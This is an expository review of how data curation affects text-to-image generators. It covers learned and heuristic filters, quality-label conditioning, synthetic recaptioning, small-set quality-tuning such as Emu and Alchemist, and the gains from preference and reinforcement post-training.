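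Alchemist is a learned filter in which a small network, the rater, gives every image a weight while a generator trains on the weighted images. The rater's training rule lowers an image's weight in proportion to the generator's loss on it, so images that are easy to learn rank highest. Ding and colleagues found that many of these were objects on plain backgrounds, while cluttered, chaotic scenes ranked lowest.

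Training on only the top fifth of this ranking gave much worse results than training on a random fifth, with an FID of 48.2 compared with 20.7. The team then discarded the top of the ranking and sampled mainly from the middle and somewhat below it, which lowered FID to 18.2. They note that training on the top of the ranking works better for text, where a low loss often means clean writing. A low loss on an image may just mean that it contains little to learn.

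A filter based on simple measurements can severely weaken a specific ability. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which developers added another filter to data they had already processed. Its criteria included limits on brightness and aspect ratio. After 1.6 million training steps, the DPG-Bench score was almost unchanged, but the score for drawing legible text fell from 0.5243 to 0.1180, and the developers dropped the filter.

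The brightness limit may be part of the cause. It rejected images with an average brightness of 0.9 or more, which would exclude a white page with black ink on less than a tenth of its surface. *LACON* used the same upper limit in every filtered set, but GenEval wouldn't reveal this kind of loss because it doesn't test whether a model can render written text.

### Why filtering does more for CLIP

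Some of the largest reported gains from curation are for CLIP models, not image generators. Much of this work uses DataComp, the forerunner of DataComp-LM, in which participants choose CLIP training data from a shared pool. In DatologyAI's *Technical Deep-Dive*, the company describes curating a DataComp pool of about a billion pairs and training CLIP models on 5.1 billion examples, counting repeats. It then tested how well they could match images and captions:

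| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Raw pool | 64.0% |
| Duplicates removed, then the 30% of pairs with the best match between image and caption | 65.9% |
| DatologyAI's curation | 75.3% |

With 43 times less training, a model trained on the company's curated data matched the accuracy of one trained on the raw pool. At equal compute, a smaller CLIP model trained on the company's data also scored up to 8.8 percentage points higher than a larger one trained on the conventionally filtered data.

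DatologyAI sells data curation, so it had a strong commercial interest in these results. The 43-fold saving comes from more than filtering, since the company's pipeline also rewrites captions and favours examples that resemble data relevant to the tests. Conventional filtering gave only 1.9 of the 11.3 points gained on this test, but about 6 of 9 on a separate set of classification tasks.

Even the gains from filtering may not carry over to image generators. CLIP learns entirely from the match between image and caption, so a wrong caption teaches it something false. Wrong captions harm generators too. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), researchers trained diffusion models on CIFAR images after giving a share of the images random wrong labels. As that share grew, the generated pictures showed the requested class less often. The paper attributes this mainly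 to a weaker link between label and image, not to worse-looking pictures.

But a developer can rewrite a bad caption and keep the image. LACON gave every image a new caption, even in the "unfiltered" set, so the filter had no bad web captions to remove. Filtering might have helped more on a pool with its original captions.

### Labelling the bad images instead of discarding them

*LACON* (short for "labeling and conditioning") proposes training on all the images and giving the model a quality label for each one.

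Each of the five measurements becomes an extra input to the denoiser. For the aesthetic score, the model has ten reference points, at 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 9.5, and learns a list of numbers for each. An image with score *s* gets a blend of these lists, in which the list for reference point *pᵢ* has a weight proportional to

exp(−(s − pᵢ)² / 2σ²)

Here *σ* is half the distance between neighbouring points. An image with a score of 5.2 gets about 67 percent of the list for 5.5, 30 percent of the list for 4.5 and a little of the others. Similar scores therefore give similar inputs. To make a picture, the user asks for a high aesthetic score and no watermark, along with the usual prompt.

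For the larger Sana model, this worked better than any of the filters:

| Method | GenEval | DPG-Bench | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, no labels | 67.0 | 75.4 | 13.5 |
| The same model, told to avoid ugliness and watermarks | 67.1 | 75.5 | 13.5 |
| Best filter (65% kept) | 68.0 | 76.1 | 13.1 |
| All images with labels | 70.9 | 77.3 | 12.0 |
| All images with labels, plus separate guidance for each quality | 71.6 | 78.1 | 11.2 |

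The last method is slower because it needs seven predictions per generation step, instead of the two in ordinary guidance. Labels also beat the best filter for the smaller Sana model and for two autoregressive models, so the result doesn't depend on one architecture. By the same rough conversion as before, adding labels to the smaller model's data raised its GenEval score about as much as training with 2.2 times the compute would, compared with 1.6 times for the best filter.

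A little probability theory shows why labels help. Without them, a model learns the mixture of all the pictures that fit a prompt, whatever their quality *q*:

p(picture | prompt) = Σ p(q | prompt) · p(picture | prompt, q)

If a tenth of the training images for some prompt have watermarks, a model that has learned the data faithfully will put watermarks on about a tenth of its pictures for that prompt. Filtering removes the watermarked images, but the model then can't learn anything else from them, such as what a rare butterfly looks like. If the images are instead labelled as watermarked or clean, the user can ask for only clean pictures, and the model still learns about butterflies from the watermarked ones. The model trained without these labels couldn't produce only clean pictures even when told to avoid watermarks, perhaps because its training captions had seldom mentioned them.

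The experiment doesn't prove that the discarded images made the difference. The images that pass the best filter still vary in quality, with aesthetic scores from 3.0 upwards, so labels might have helped there too, but the team didn't train a labelled model on them. If such a model also scored 71, the lowest-quality 35 percent of the images would have contributed nothing.

Other researchers have found different ways to use poor images. Daras, Klivans and Rodriguez-Munoz (2025), in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, rely on the fact that a blurred photograph is almost indistinguishable from a sharp one under heavy noise, so the blurred one can teach a model the broad layout of a scene without teaching it to blur. They tested the approach on images damaged by blur and compression, and also report better quality and more variety in text-to-image generation. Dufour and colleagues, whose work *A2BM* (2026)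 summarises, kept badly captioned images and told the model how accurate each caption was. The resulting pictures followed their prompts more closely.

So poor images seem to harm a generator mainly when they aren't labeled as poor during training. This is a reason not to discard them, but it doesn't support Sutton's side much, because the labels come from the same kind of aesthetic scores and watermark detectors that a filter uses, and someone still has to decide which qualities to measure.

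## How much do better captions contribute?

Every image in the *LACON* experiments had a new caption, so those experiments can't measure the effect of better captions. Other researchers have changed only the captions and kept the images and the network the same.

### What web text leaves out

The captions in web collections mostly come from alt-text, which web pages attach to images. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, OpenAI's 2023 paper on DALL-E 3, list what people who write it tend to omit: background objects such as the sink in a kitchen, the number and position of things, their colours and sizes, and any writing in the picture. Some alt-text is just an advertisement or a joke. (The lead author is the same Betker who wrote that the dataset determines everything.)

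The paper gives three captions for one photograph of a bathroom:

| Kind of caption | Text |
|---|---|
| Alt-text | "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk" |
| Short synthetic caption | "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor" |
| Dense synthetic caption | A long description that mentions the freestanding white tub, the wooden wall behind it, three pendant lights above it, a large window and a potted plant |

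A model trained on the alt-text gets a picture of three lamps with nothing to connect it to the word "three". Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of three dogs, but only 20 of their captions include the number. The model learns nothing about counting from the other 980. Another 20 captions in the collection use phrases like "three reasons to adopt a dog" beside a picture of one dog. If the model can't distinguish the two uses of "three", it will draw three dogs for about half the prompts that ask for them. Colours are harder still, because the caption has to specify which object each colour belongs to.

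### OpenAI's experiment

Betker and colleagues built a captioner, a language model that also receives a numerical summary of the image from CLIP. Training maximises

Σ log P(tⱼ | earlier tokens, F(i))

where *tⱼ* is the next token of the caption and *F(i)* is the summary of image *i*. The captioner learned from ordinary image-text pairs, so at first it was as reluctant to describe details as the people who wrote them. The team therefore fine-tuned it on a small set of captions that described only the main subject. They then fine-tuned the original captioner again, this time on long captions that also covered the surroundings, style, colours and visible text.

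Next they trained three identical diffusion models on the same images, each for about a billion examples. One used only the original captions, one used 95 percent short synthetic captions, and one used 95 percent dense synthetic captions. They compared the models by CLIP score, which is CLIP's estimate of how well a picture matches a text. When tested with original captions, both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the one trained only on original captions, and all scores were roughly between 26 and 27. When tested with dense captions, the models scored between about 31 and 33.5, and the advantage of training on synthetic captions was much clearer.

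The second test favours the new captions, because the same captioner wrote the test text and the training text. The small gain on the original captions is therefore more convincing evidence. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) also found improvements on every measure, but it fine-tuned an existing generator on synthetic captions instead of training one from scratch.

Betker and colleagues also compared mixes with 65, 80, 90 and 95 percent dense synthetic captions. The 65 percent mix did so badly that they stopped testing it midway, and among the others, a higher share of synthetic captions was always better. They still used 5 percent original captions for DALL-E 3, because a generator can become dependent on patterns in the synthetic ones. If every training caption ends with a full stop or starts with "a", prompts without those features may work less well. Including captions written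 by people makes the training text less uniform.

DALL-E 3 followed prompts much better than DALL-E 2, but OpenAI had also made many other improvements, so "Improving Image Generation with Better Captions" warns that the difference doesn't measure the effect of captions alone.

### Which skills improve

A test for Stable Diffusion 3 shows more clearly what a generator learns from better captions. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, trained two models for 250,000 steps each. One used the original captions, and the other used an equal mix of original captions and ones written by CogVLM, an existing vision-language model. These are their success rates on GenEval:

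| Task | Original captions | Half synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Two objects | 41.4% | 52.5% |
| Counting | 33.4% | 41.6% |
| Colour of one object | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| Right colour on each of two objects | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| Position | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Overall | 43.3% | 49.8% |

The gains were in skills that models learn poorly from alt-text. The success rate for placing objects nearly tripled, though it remained low. Scores for single objects and their colours did not improve, perhaps because these appear often enough in web text. The overall gain of 6.5 points is about the same as the 6.2 points that *LACON* reports from a larger model with roughly four times the training compute. The two studies used different models and data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better captions can matter as much as a substantial increase in scale.

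Esser and colleagues kept half of the original captions, for a different reason from OpenAI's. They worried that the generator would forget concepts that CogVLM couldn't recognize. *Stretching Each Dollar* (2024) includes an example of how this can happen, in which the synthetic caption for a picture of a Legacy Power Wagon mentions only a red truck on a dirt road. A model can't learn from that caption what a Power Wagon looks like. Esser and colleagues tested only one mix, so their result doesn't show that half is the best share.

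Newer systems are designed to preserve names without keeping all the bad text. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) keeps a web caption if CLIP scores it as a good match for the image, and replaces it otherwise. According to AI Engineer, Krea first extracts any visible writing and adds known facts, such as the name of a person in the picture, then passes all this to the captioner. Even so, Krea's team could not get its captioner to mention the white wall around photographed paintings, so the team removed many of those pictures or used them less often.

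### How far captions can take a small dataset

ImageNet has about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with the name of one object rather than a caption. Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used it to train text-to-image models from scratch in *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?* A diffusion transformer scored 0.11 on the GenEval benchmark when trained with captions such as "an image of golden retriever", and 0.55 when trained with long captions from LLaVA, a vision-language model. A second network with a quite different design went from 0.17 to 0.55 with the same change in captions.

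This effect is far larger than the one in the Stable Diffusion 3 test, partly because the starting point was so poor. The class names cover only about a thousand concepts and don't describe positions or actions. They don't include "person", even though many of the photographs show people.

Two of the networks trained on compressed images began to overfit early, at around 200,000 steps. To counter this, the team made new pictures by pasting a photograph of one thing onto a photograph of another, and had LLaVA describe the result as a single scene. One of these pictures shows a husky in the snow beside a glass of red wine. To stop the generator from learning to draw the seams, the team used these composites only at noise levels high enough to hide them:

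- If the noise level *t* is at or below a threshold *τ*, train on an original photograph.
- If *t* is above *τ*, train on a composite with probability 0.25 and on an original otherwise.

The composites raised the GenEval scores of three networks by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. The score of a fourth network, which works directly on pixels without an autoencoder, dropped from 0.54 to 0.50. Degeorge and colleagues think the autoencoder smooths the composites' unnatural edges. The same change to the data can therefore help one architecture and harm another.

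The best model has 1 billion parameters and also receives scores from several reward models as inputs during training, much like *LACON*'s quality labels. It scores 0.67 on GenEval and 81.2 on DPG-Bench. SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion with 3.5 billion parameters and more than a thousand times as many training images, scores 0.55 and 74.7. The latest abstract reports a 12-point lead over SDXL on DPG-Bench, but the paper's tables show that lead on GenEval and a 6.5-point lead on DPG-Bench. The abstract of an earlier version, *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?*, reported leads of 2 points on GenEval and 5 on DPG-Bench with a tenth of SDXL's parameters.

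Some of the lead on GenEval may come from expanding the test prompts. Degeorge and colleagues expanded the short prompts in their main experiments, and in side tests doing so raised the score by up to 9 points.

The model also has clear weaknesses. It scores 0.47 for counting, whereas FLUX-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model with the same overall score, gets 0.79. When a prompt combines unrelated things, models trained on composites sometimes draw two separate pictures with a visible seam. These models approximate unfamiliar concepts from parts of familiar ones, and their pictures score lower on aesthetics than SDXL's.

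Such a model is probably almost unable to write text in its images. Zeng and colleagues trained a generator on ImageNet-22K, a dataset more than ten times as large, and it scored 0.007 out of 1 on a test of writing long texts. Few of the photographs contain any writing, and captions can't make up for the missing examples.

Making the network larger didn't solve this either. Degeorge and colleagues tried three sizes of the same design, which scored 0.61, 0.58 and 0.61 on GenEval, from smallest to largest. They suspect that the smallest had already learned most of what can be learned from ImageNet about composing a scene.

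### Long captions and short prompts

Few users describe a picture in a hundred words. A generator trained entirely on dense captions may therefore do badly when someone simply types "a photo of a bench". Zeng and colleagues measured this by training models on ImageNet-22K with different mixes of long and short captions, all written by the same vision-language model. They then tested each model with GenEval's short prompts, with the same prompts repeated 12 times, and with longer versions written by a small language model:

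| Share of long captions | Short prompts | Repeated 12 times | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repeating the prompt raised the score of the model trained only on long captions from 0.17 to 0.49, even though repetition adds no information. Much of the problem is therefore that the prompts are too short. Rewriting them works even better because it produces text that resembles the training captions.

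Zeng and colleagues trained their final model only on long captions and rewrote every prompt. In their results, a mix with 60 percent long captions looks at least as good, since it gave the same score on rewritten prompts and a much better one on short prompts. This would matter to a developer whose users can turn rewriting off.

OpenAI had already adopted this remedy for DALL-E 3, using GPT-4 to expand prompts. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, an AI judge accepted 70.4 percent of DALL-E 3's pictures without expansion and 81.0 percent with it. The same expanded prompts raised DALL-E 2's score by only 3.4 points and SDXL's by 4.2, which fits the idea that expansion helps most when a model has trained on similar text.

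A rewriter can make a prompt easier for the generator to interpret. GPT-4, for example, turned one badly misspelled prompt about a boat into a clear description. A benchmark score with rewriting therefore measures two models together. The rewriter also chooses details that the user left open. In AI Engineer's example, "a horse in a field" becomes a prompt for a photograph in natural daylight with the horse's whole body visible, though the user might have wanted a painting of a horse at night.

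Developers can improve a rewriter without retraining the generator. *Lens* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Microsoft image generator, describes repeatedly giving summaries of failed pictures to GPT-5.5 and asking it to revise the rewriter's instructions.

### Longer, more accurate or more varied?

Chen and colleagues also compared caption lengths on a much larger set, of 130 million images. They trained three identical 1.2-billion-parameter generators on GPT-4.1 captions: one on brief captions, one on dense captions and one on an equal mix. The model trained only on dense captions did best on GenEval.

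But GenEval doesn't measure variety. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, made more than 39 million captions for 1 million images and tested models with prompts at four levels of detail. They found that long, descriptive captions were not always better than short, noisy ones, because the long ones led to blander and less varied pictures.

*Precision or Recall?* (2024) compares the effects of a caption's precision (how much of it is true) and its recall (how much of the picture it covers). Both helped generators match their prompts, but precision helped more. A captioner that invents details to fill a paragraph could therefore do more harm than one that omits real ones.

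Such errors affected DALL-E 3. Its captioner often made up plant and bird species, and the generator was unreliable when asked for a particular species. The captioner also described objects' positions poorly, and DALL-E 3 struggled with phrases like "to the left of". *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes a captioner meant to avoid these mistakes. The captioner learns from cases where several teacher models disagree, checks objects and positions one by one, and describes uncertain details in more general terms.

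Another option is to write several captions for each image, as Aubin and colleagues did for MONET. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports better pictures after mixing five synthetic captions per image with the original text. In Zeng and colleagues' test, going from one caption to five raised a score for prompt-following and beauty from 50.8 to 51.9 but barely changed the DPG-Bench score. The extra captions helped more when there were few images.

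Betker and colleagues wanted captions to vary in style, but Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues argue in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* that captions should all have the same structure. These positions conflict less when prompts are rewritten, because a language model can put any prompt into the required format. Uniform captions are riskier when users' prompts go straight to the generator.

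### Is this really curation?

Recaptioning counts as curation here, but much of the new captions' content comes from the captioning model, which itself results from large-scale training and network design. In the talk that AI Engineer describes, Lee called progress in image generation a proxy for progress in vision-language models.

Zeng and colleagues' experiments help to separate the two contributions. When they kept the captioner the same and asked for a detailed paragraph instead of one short sentence, the GenEval score on rewritten prompts rose from 0.60 to 0.73. That gain comes from a choice about what to describe, which is curation in the ordinary sense. When they kept the instruction the same and compared five captioners with 2 to 30 billion parameters, the choice of captioner also made a substantial difference. That gain depends on how someone else built and trained the captioner.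 (The captioners that gave better results also tended to write longer captions, so part of their advantage may be length.)

The ImageNet model also depended on other models' training. Its generator trained on 1.2 million photographs, but LLaVA had learned from other data how to describe pictures, and a pretrained text encoder supplied knowledge of language. The figure "one thousandth of the training images" covers only the images used to train the generator.

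Comparisons of training compute can leave out captioners in the same way. Chen and colleagues report that Lens took 192,000 GPU-hours to train, about 19 percent of the training compute of Z-Image, a larger model. They don't count the captioning of 800 million images by GPT-4.1, on the grounds that later models can reuse the captions. MONET's recaptioning took about 138,000 GPU-hours for roughly 104 million images. At that rate, captioning 800 million images would take about a million GPU-hours. Lens needed only one caption per image and used a different captioner, so the true figure could be much lower. But even at a fifth of MONET's GPU-hours per image, captioning would have taken about as many GPU-hours as training Lens.

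## Why can a few thousand chosen images change how a generator's pictures look?

Better captions help a generator draw what a prompt describes, but they don't make the result attractive. A model pretrained on web images has learned from snapshots, adverts and product photos, and many of its pictures look like them. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues at Meta (2023) pretrained a generator of the same name on 1.1 billion captioned images, then changed the look of its pictures by briefly training it on 2,000 outstanding images. They called this second stage quality-tuning.

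### From billions of images to 2,000

The team started with a pool of billions of images and narrowed it in four steps:

| Step | Images left |
|---|---|
| Automatic filters remove offensive content, low aesthetic scores, images covered in text, and captions that don't fit | a few hundred million |
| More automatic steps check size and shape, balance subjects such as food and portraits, and use signals such as the number of likes | 200,000 |
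| General annotators reject poor and average images | 20,000 |
| Specialists in photography keep only the best | 2,000 |

At most about one image in a million survived, a far smaller share than pretraining filters keep.

The specialists followed written guidelines and looked for balanced composition, light from an angle, vivid colours with strong contrast, and clear depth between the subject and an uncluttered background. They also answered more subjective questions, such as whether the image told a compelling story and whether it was among the best photos they had ever seen of its subject. The team then wrote the captions by hand.

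### What the 2,000 images changed

Dai and colleagues compared Emu with its own pretrained version on 1,600 prompts from PartiPrompts, a standard collection, and 2,100 prompts based on real users' requests. For each pair of pictures, five annotators who did not see the prompt judged which looked better, and three annotators judged which matched the prompt better.

| Question | Prompts | Preferred Emu | Preferred the pretrained version |
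|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | PartiPrompts | 82.9% | 15.4% |
| Looks | User prompts | 91.2% | 7.9% |
| Match with prompt | PartiPrompts | 36.7% | 21.0% |
| Match with prompt | User prompts | 47.9% | 18.5% |

The two versions have the same architecture and pretraining, so the 2,000 images and their captions must account for the difference. Dai and colleagues suspect that the handwritten captions helped the pictures match their prompts. However, they didn't tune another copy on 2,000 ordinary images with equally good captions, so we can't tell how much the specialists' choice of images contributed.

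Annotators also preferred Emu's looks to SDXL's, by 68.4 percent on PartiPrompts and 71.3 percent on the user prompts. This is weaker evidence for quality-tuning because the two models differ in architecture, including the autoencoder, and in pretraining data. But SDXL also served as a fixed opponent for versions of Emu tuned on random subsets of the 2,000 images, which is more informative. The last column converts the votes into a lead on the Elo scale, using 400·log₁₀(wins/losses):

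| Images used for tuning | Preferred Emu | Preferred SDXL | Emu's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 73.9% | −190 |
| 100 | 60.3% | 38.2% | 79 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 35.0% | 103 |
| 2,000 | 67.0% | 30.4% | 137 |

Without quality-tuning, Emu lost to SDXL by a wide margin. The first 100 of the 2,000 tuning images produced 82 percent of the total gain in Elo points.

Quality-tuning also worked on two quite different designs, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels and a masked generative transformer, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The team trained both from scratch and then tuned them on 2,000 images. The pictures from both models improved significantly in looks and in how well they matched the prompt, so the method doesn't depend on one architecture.

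### Hundreds of passes over the same pictures

Dai and colleagues tuned Emu for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images each. That is up to 960,000 training examples, or 480 passes over the 2,000 images, but less than a thousandth of one pass over the pretraining set.

With so much repetition, the model can start to memorise the images and get worse at depicting other subjects. The team therefore stopped training early, at a point they found by trial, although the training loss was still falling. The loss also falls when a model memorises, so it is a poor guide to when to stop.

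### Selecting from what the model already knows

A hundred photographs can't teach a model what thousands of different things look like. Dai and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model is "already capable of generating highly aesthetic images" but doesn't do so consistently. On this view, tuning restricts the output to the best of what the model can already draw.

As with *LACON*'s quality labels, the idea is that pretraining teaches the model what both good and bad pictures look like. Quality-tuning then mostly changes how often the model produces each kind. If the same change works for every subject, a few examples may be enough to teach it.

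Some of Emu's results fit this explanation. The specialists' guidelines were for photographs, yet sketches and cartoons improved too. Dai and colleagues also warn that a tuned model may still have trouble generating objects it didn't learn properly in pretraining.

There is a more direct test. Suppose that an untuned model produces a picture as good as the tuned model's with probability *p*. The chance of getting at least one in *k* attempts is

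1 − (1 − p)^k

If *p*, the chance that the untuned model makes a good picture on one attempt, is 0.2, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 83 percent of the time. So if tuning only selects among pictures the model can already make, a user can get similar results by generating several with the untuned model and keeping the best. Even many attempts may not be enough if tuning teaches the model something new. Dai and colleagues don't report comparing the tuned model with the best of several untuned pictures, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

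### The same idea in language models

Earlier in 2023, another team that included Meta researchers had made a similar claim about language models. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. They took 750 from online communities and wrote or adapted the rest. People rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's for 43 percent of 300 test prompts, and equal to or better than Google Bard's for 58 percent.

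Under Zhou and colleagues' superficial alignment hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. In tests on a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts helped, but up to 16 times as many examples of similar quality did not. Adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 fine-tuning examples raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2 to 76.1 percent.

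As with Emu, the loss was a poor guide to when to stop training. The model became worse at predicting unseen text while its answers improved, so the team chose the stopping point by hand.

Later work supports the hypothesis for style but not for every skill. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned several language models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting errors largely disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with thousands more.

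They also tuned one copy of a model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7 percent of the test problems correctly, and the mathematics copy 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers to the same problems 84.4 percent of the time. A preference test can therefore reward a pleasant style even when the answer is wrong. Emu's annotators judged looks without seeing the prompt, so they couldn't judge whether a picture had the number of dogs the prompt asked for.

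Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by how much information the adaptation requires. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a pretrained model *θ*, they measure

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

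The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a well-chosen prompt. If a task is hard without the model but needs only a short program with it, the model already contains most of the information the task requires.

Nobody can compute this length exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. Reaching the best scores usually took megabytes or gigabytes when the model had only been pretrained, but far less after further training. Later training may therefore add little new knowledge but make existing knowledge much easier to use.

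### Using a generator to choose the images

Meta didn't publish Emu's 2,000 images. The Russian company Yandex later released a set of 3,350, which Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Alchemist: Turning Public Text-to-Image Data into Generative Gold*. This Alchemist is unrelated to the learned filter of the same name. Yandex reduced about 10 billion images to 300 million with filters for safety, size, quality and duplicates, then used a pretrained diffusion model to score the remaining images.

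The score relies on cross-attention, the part of a denoiser that connects words to regions of a picture. The team fed each image to the model with a fixed list of words such as "aesthetic", "complex" and "blurry", and measured how strongly each word activated each layer. They used 1,000 images they had already rated by hand to find the combinations of word and layer that best separated good images from poor ones. An image's score is the sum of its activations for those combinations.

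The team tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on the 3,350 highest-scoring images, with new captions written in the style of users' prompts. Three experts compared each pair of pictures. These are the tuned models' win rates against the originals:

| Model | Looks | Complexity | Match with prompt | Fewer defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 64% | 78% | 53% | 47% |
| SD 2.1 | 69% | 81% | 57% | 56% |
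| SDXL | 61% | 78% | 52% | 51% |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 57% | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 62% | 72% | 49% | 41% |

The pictures became richer and more attractive, but they generally didn't match their prompts any better. SD 3.5 Large also produced more visible defects, perhaps because a complex scene has more places where they can occur.

Tuning took 12 to 576 GPU-hours, at most 0.3 percent of what Microsoft's team used to train Lens. Scoring 300 million images with a diffusion model probably took more compute than the tuning. Tuned versions of SDXL and SD 3.5 Medium matched FLUX.1-dev in looks and complexity, despite having about a quarter of its parameters.

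To control for the choice of images, which Emu's experiments did not do, the team also tuned each model on 3,350 LAION images with aesthetic scores of at least 6.5. Experts preferred the look of the Alchemist versions' pictures to that of these control versions in 56 to 60 percent of comparisons. For SDXL and SD 3.5 Medium, that lead was about as large as the lead over the untuned model, so the LAION images had apparently done little to improve how those models' pictures looked. A high aesthetic score therefore isn't enough to make an image useful for tuning.

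A bad choice of images can also harm more than style. When the team replaced the diffusion-based score with a combination of standard classifiers for quality, beauty and complexity, the tuned models became much worse at following prompts. Experts preferred the Alchemist versions for prompt following in 78 to 94 percent of comparisons. The team blames strict thresholds that left too narrow a range of subjects.

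Larger sets of about 7,000 and 19,000 images gave worse results overall than the set of 3,350, but the Yandex team had to lower the threshold to get more images. Emu worked better with 2,000 images than with 100, and Dai and colleagues drew their subsets at random from equally good images. Together, the results suggest that more images help a little if their quality stays the same, but not enough to make up for lower quality.

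### Six million pictures from other generators

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-T2I*, built a much larger public fine-tuning set, with about 6.1 million pictures made by other generators, mostly one called Z-Image, and 168,424 photographs. They report that a high-quality photograph often costs more than $10 to license, so licensing six million could cost over $60 million. Such licences also usually forbid sharing the images with others.

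The team began with 44.8 million prompts written by a language model, but nearly 90 percent were near-duplicates. For each prompt that remained after these were removed and later checks were run, they generated up to three pictures and kept the one with the highest aesthetic score. A vision-language model then rejected any picture with a visible mistake, such as an extra finger or the wrong number of objects. This check and a minimum aesthetic score together removed about 70 percent of the pictures.

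Tuning two older models for about one pass over the data improved both. For LlamaGen, an autoregressive generator, people preferred the tuned version's looks 80.7 percent of the time and its match with the prompt 65.3 percent of the time. Its GenEval score rose from 0.32 to 0.41, and its counting score from 0.21 to 0.37. SDXL's GenEval score rose from 0.55 to 0.61.

This set improved the generator's skills as well as the look of its pictures, much as larger sets of mathematics problems improved reasoning in language models. But the team didn't try a small sample of its own data, so the improvement may not depend on having millions of pictures. The pictures also carry over some of what Z-Image learned from its training data, so this is partly a case of one model learning from another.

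Ma and colleagues also point out that people used to favour highly stylised pictures but now prefer ones that could pass for photographs. Emu's guidelines, with their vivid colours and strong contrast, may already be somewhat dated. A small tuning set is easy to replace when tastes change, unlike a filter applied before pretraining.

### What developers do after quality-tuning

Developers still choose fine-tuning images by hand, although the sets have grown. For *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), ordinary annotators and then art experts cut about 10 million images to 45,000 with strict rules, or 153,000 with looser ones. The developers fine-tuned separate copies of the model on different subjects, such as animals and architecture, and averaged the copies' parameters. In *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), developers first decide which kinds of picture matter most to users, then collect images for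 each.

Developers now often follow quality-tuning with training on the model's own pictures. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) and *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) both describe doing this with direct preference optimization (DPO) and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

DPO learns from pairs in which one picture is better than the other. *NextStep-1* (2025) describes a simple way to make the pairs. The fine-tuned model generates 16 pictures for a prompt, and a second model trained on human preferences scores them. The developers then pick a winner at random from the top four and a loser from the other twelve. For a winner *A* and a loser *B*, training reduces

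loss = −log S(β·[log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here *p* is the probability under the current model, *p₀* is the probability under the model before this stage, *β* is a constant, and *S* is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser. Since diffusion models can't easily compute these probabilities, developers estimate them from denoising errors.

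GRPO has the model generate a group of pictures for each prompt during training, and a reward model or an automatic test scores them. Each picture then gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

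Fine-tuning on chosen images teaches a model to imitate them, so the images limit what it can learn. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) presents preference-based training as a way past that limit.

### How much of the improvement comes from the later stages?

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) applied the test of repeated attempts to reinforcement learning. They studied SD 3.5 Medium before and after GRPO training, which had raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. They generated 32 pictures for each of 553 prompts and used a stricter version of GenEval that also rejects surplus objects:

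| Skill | Success before | Success after | Attempts the old model needs to match one by the new |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 84% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 94% | 8 |
| Colour of one object | 71% | 89% | 5 |
| Right colour on each of two objects | 37% | 79% | 8 |
| Position | 16% | 94% | more than 128 |

For most skills, the original model could already produce a correct picture within a few attempts, and training made it do so more reliably. Generating eight pictures with the original model and having the automatic judge pick one would have given 90 percent of the improvement on the first five skills. Dai and colleagues proposed this kind of selection for how pictures look.

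The results for position were different. On 31 of the 100 position prompts, the original model never succeeded in 32 attempts, but the trained model succeeded 93 percent of the time. The original could often draw both objects but seldom put them where the prompt asked. Choosing the best of eight pictures would have given only 41 percent of the improvement in position.

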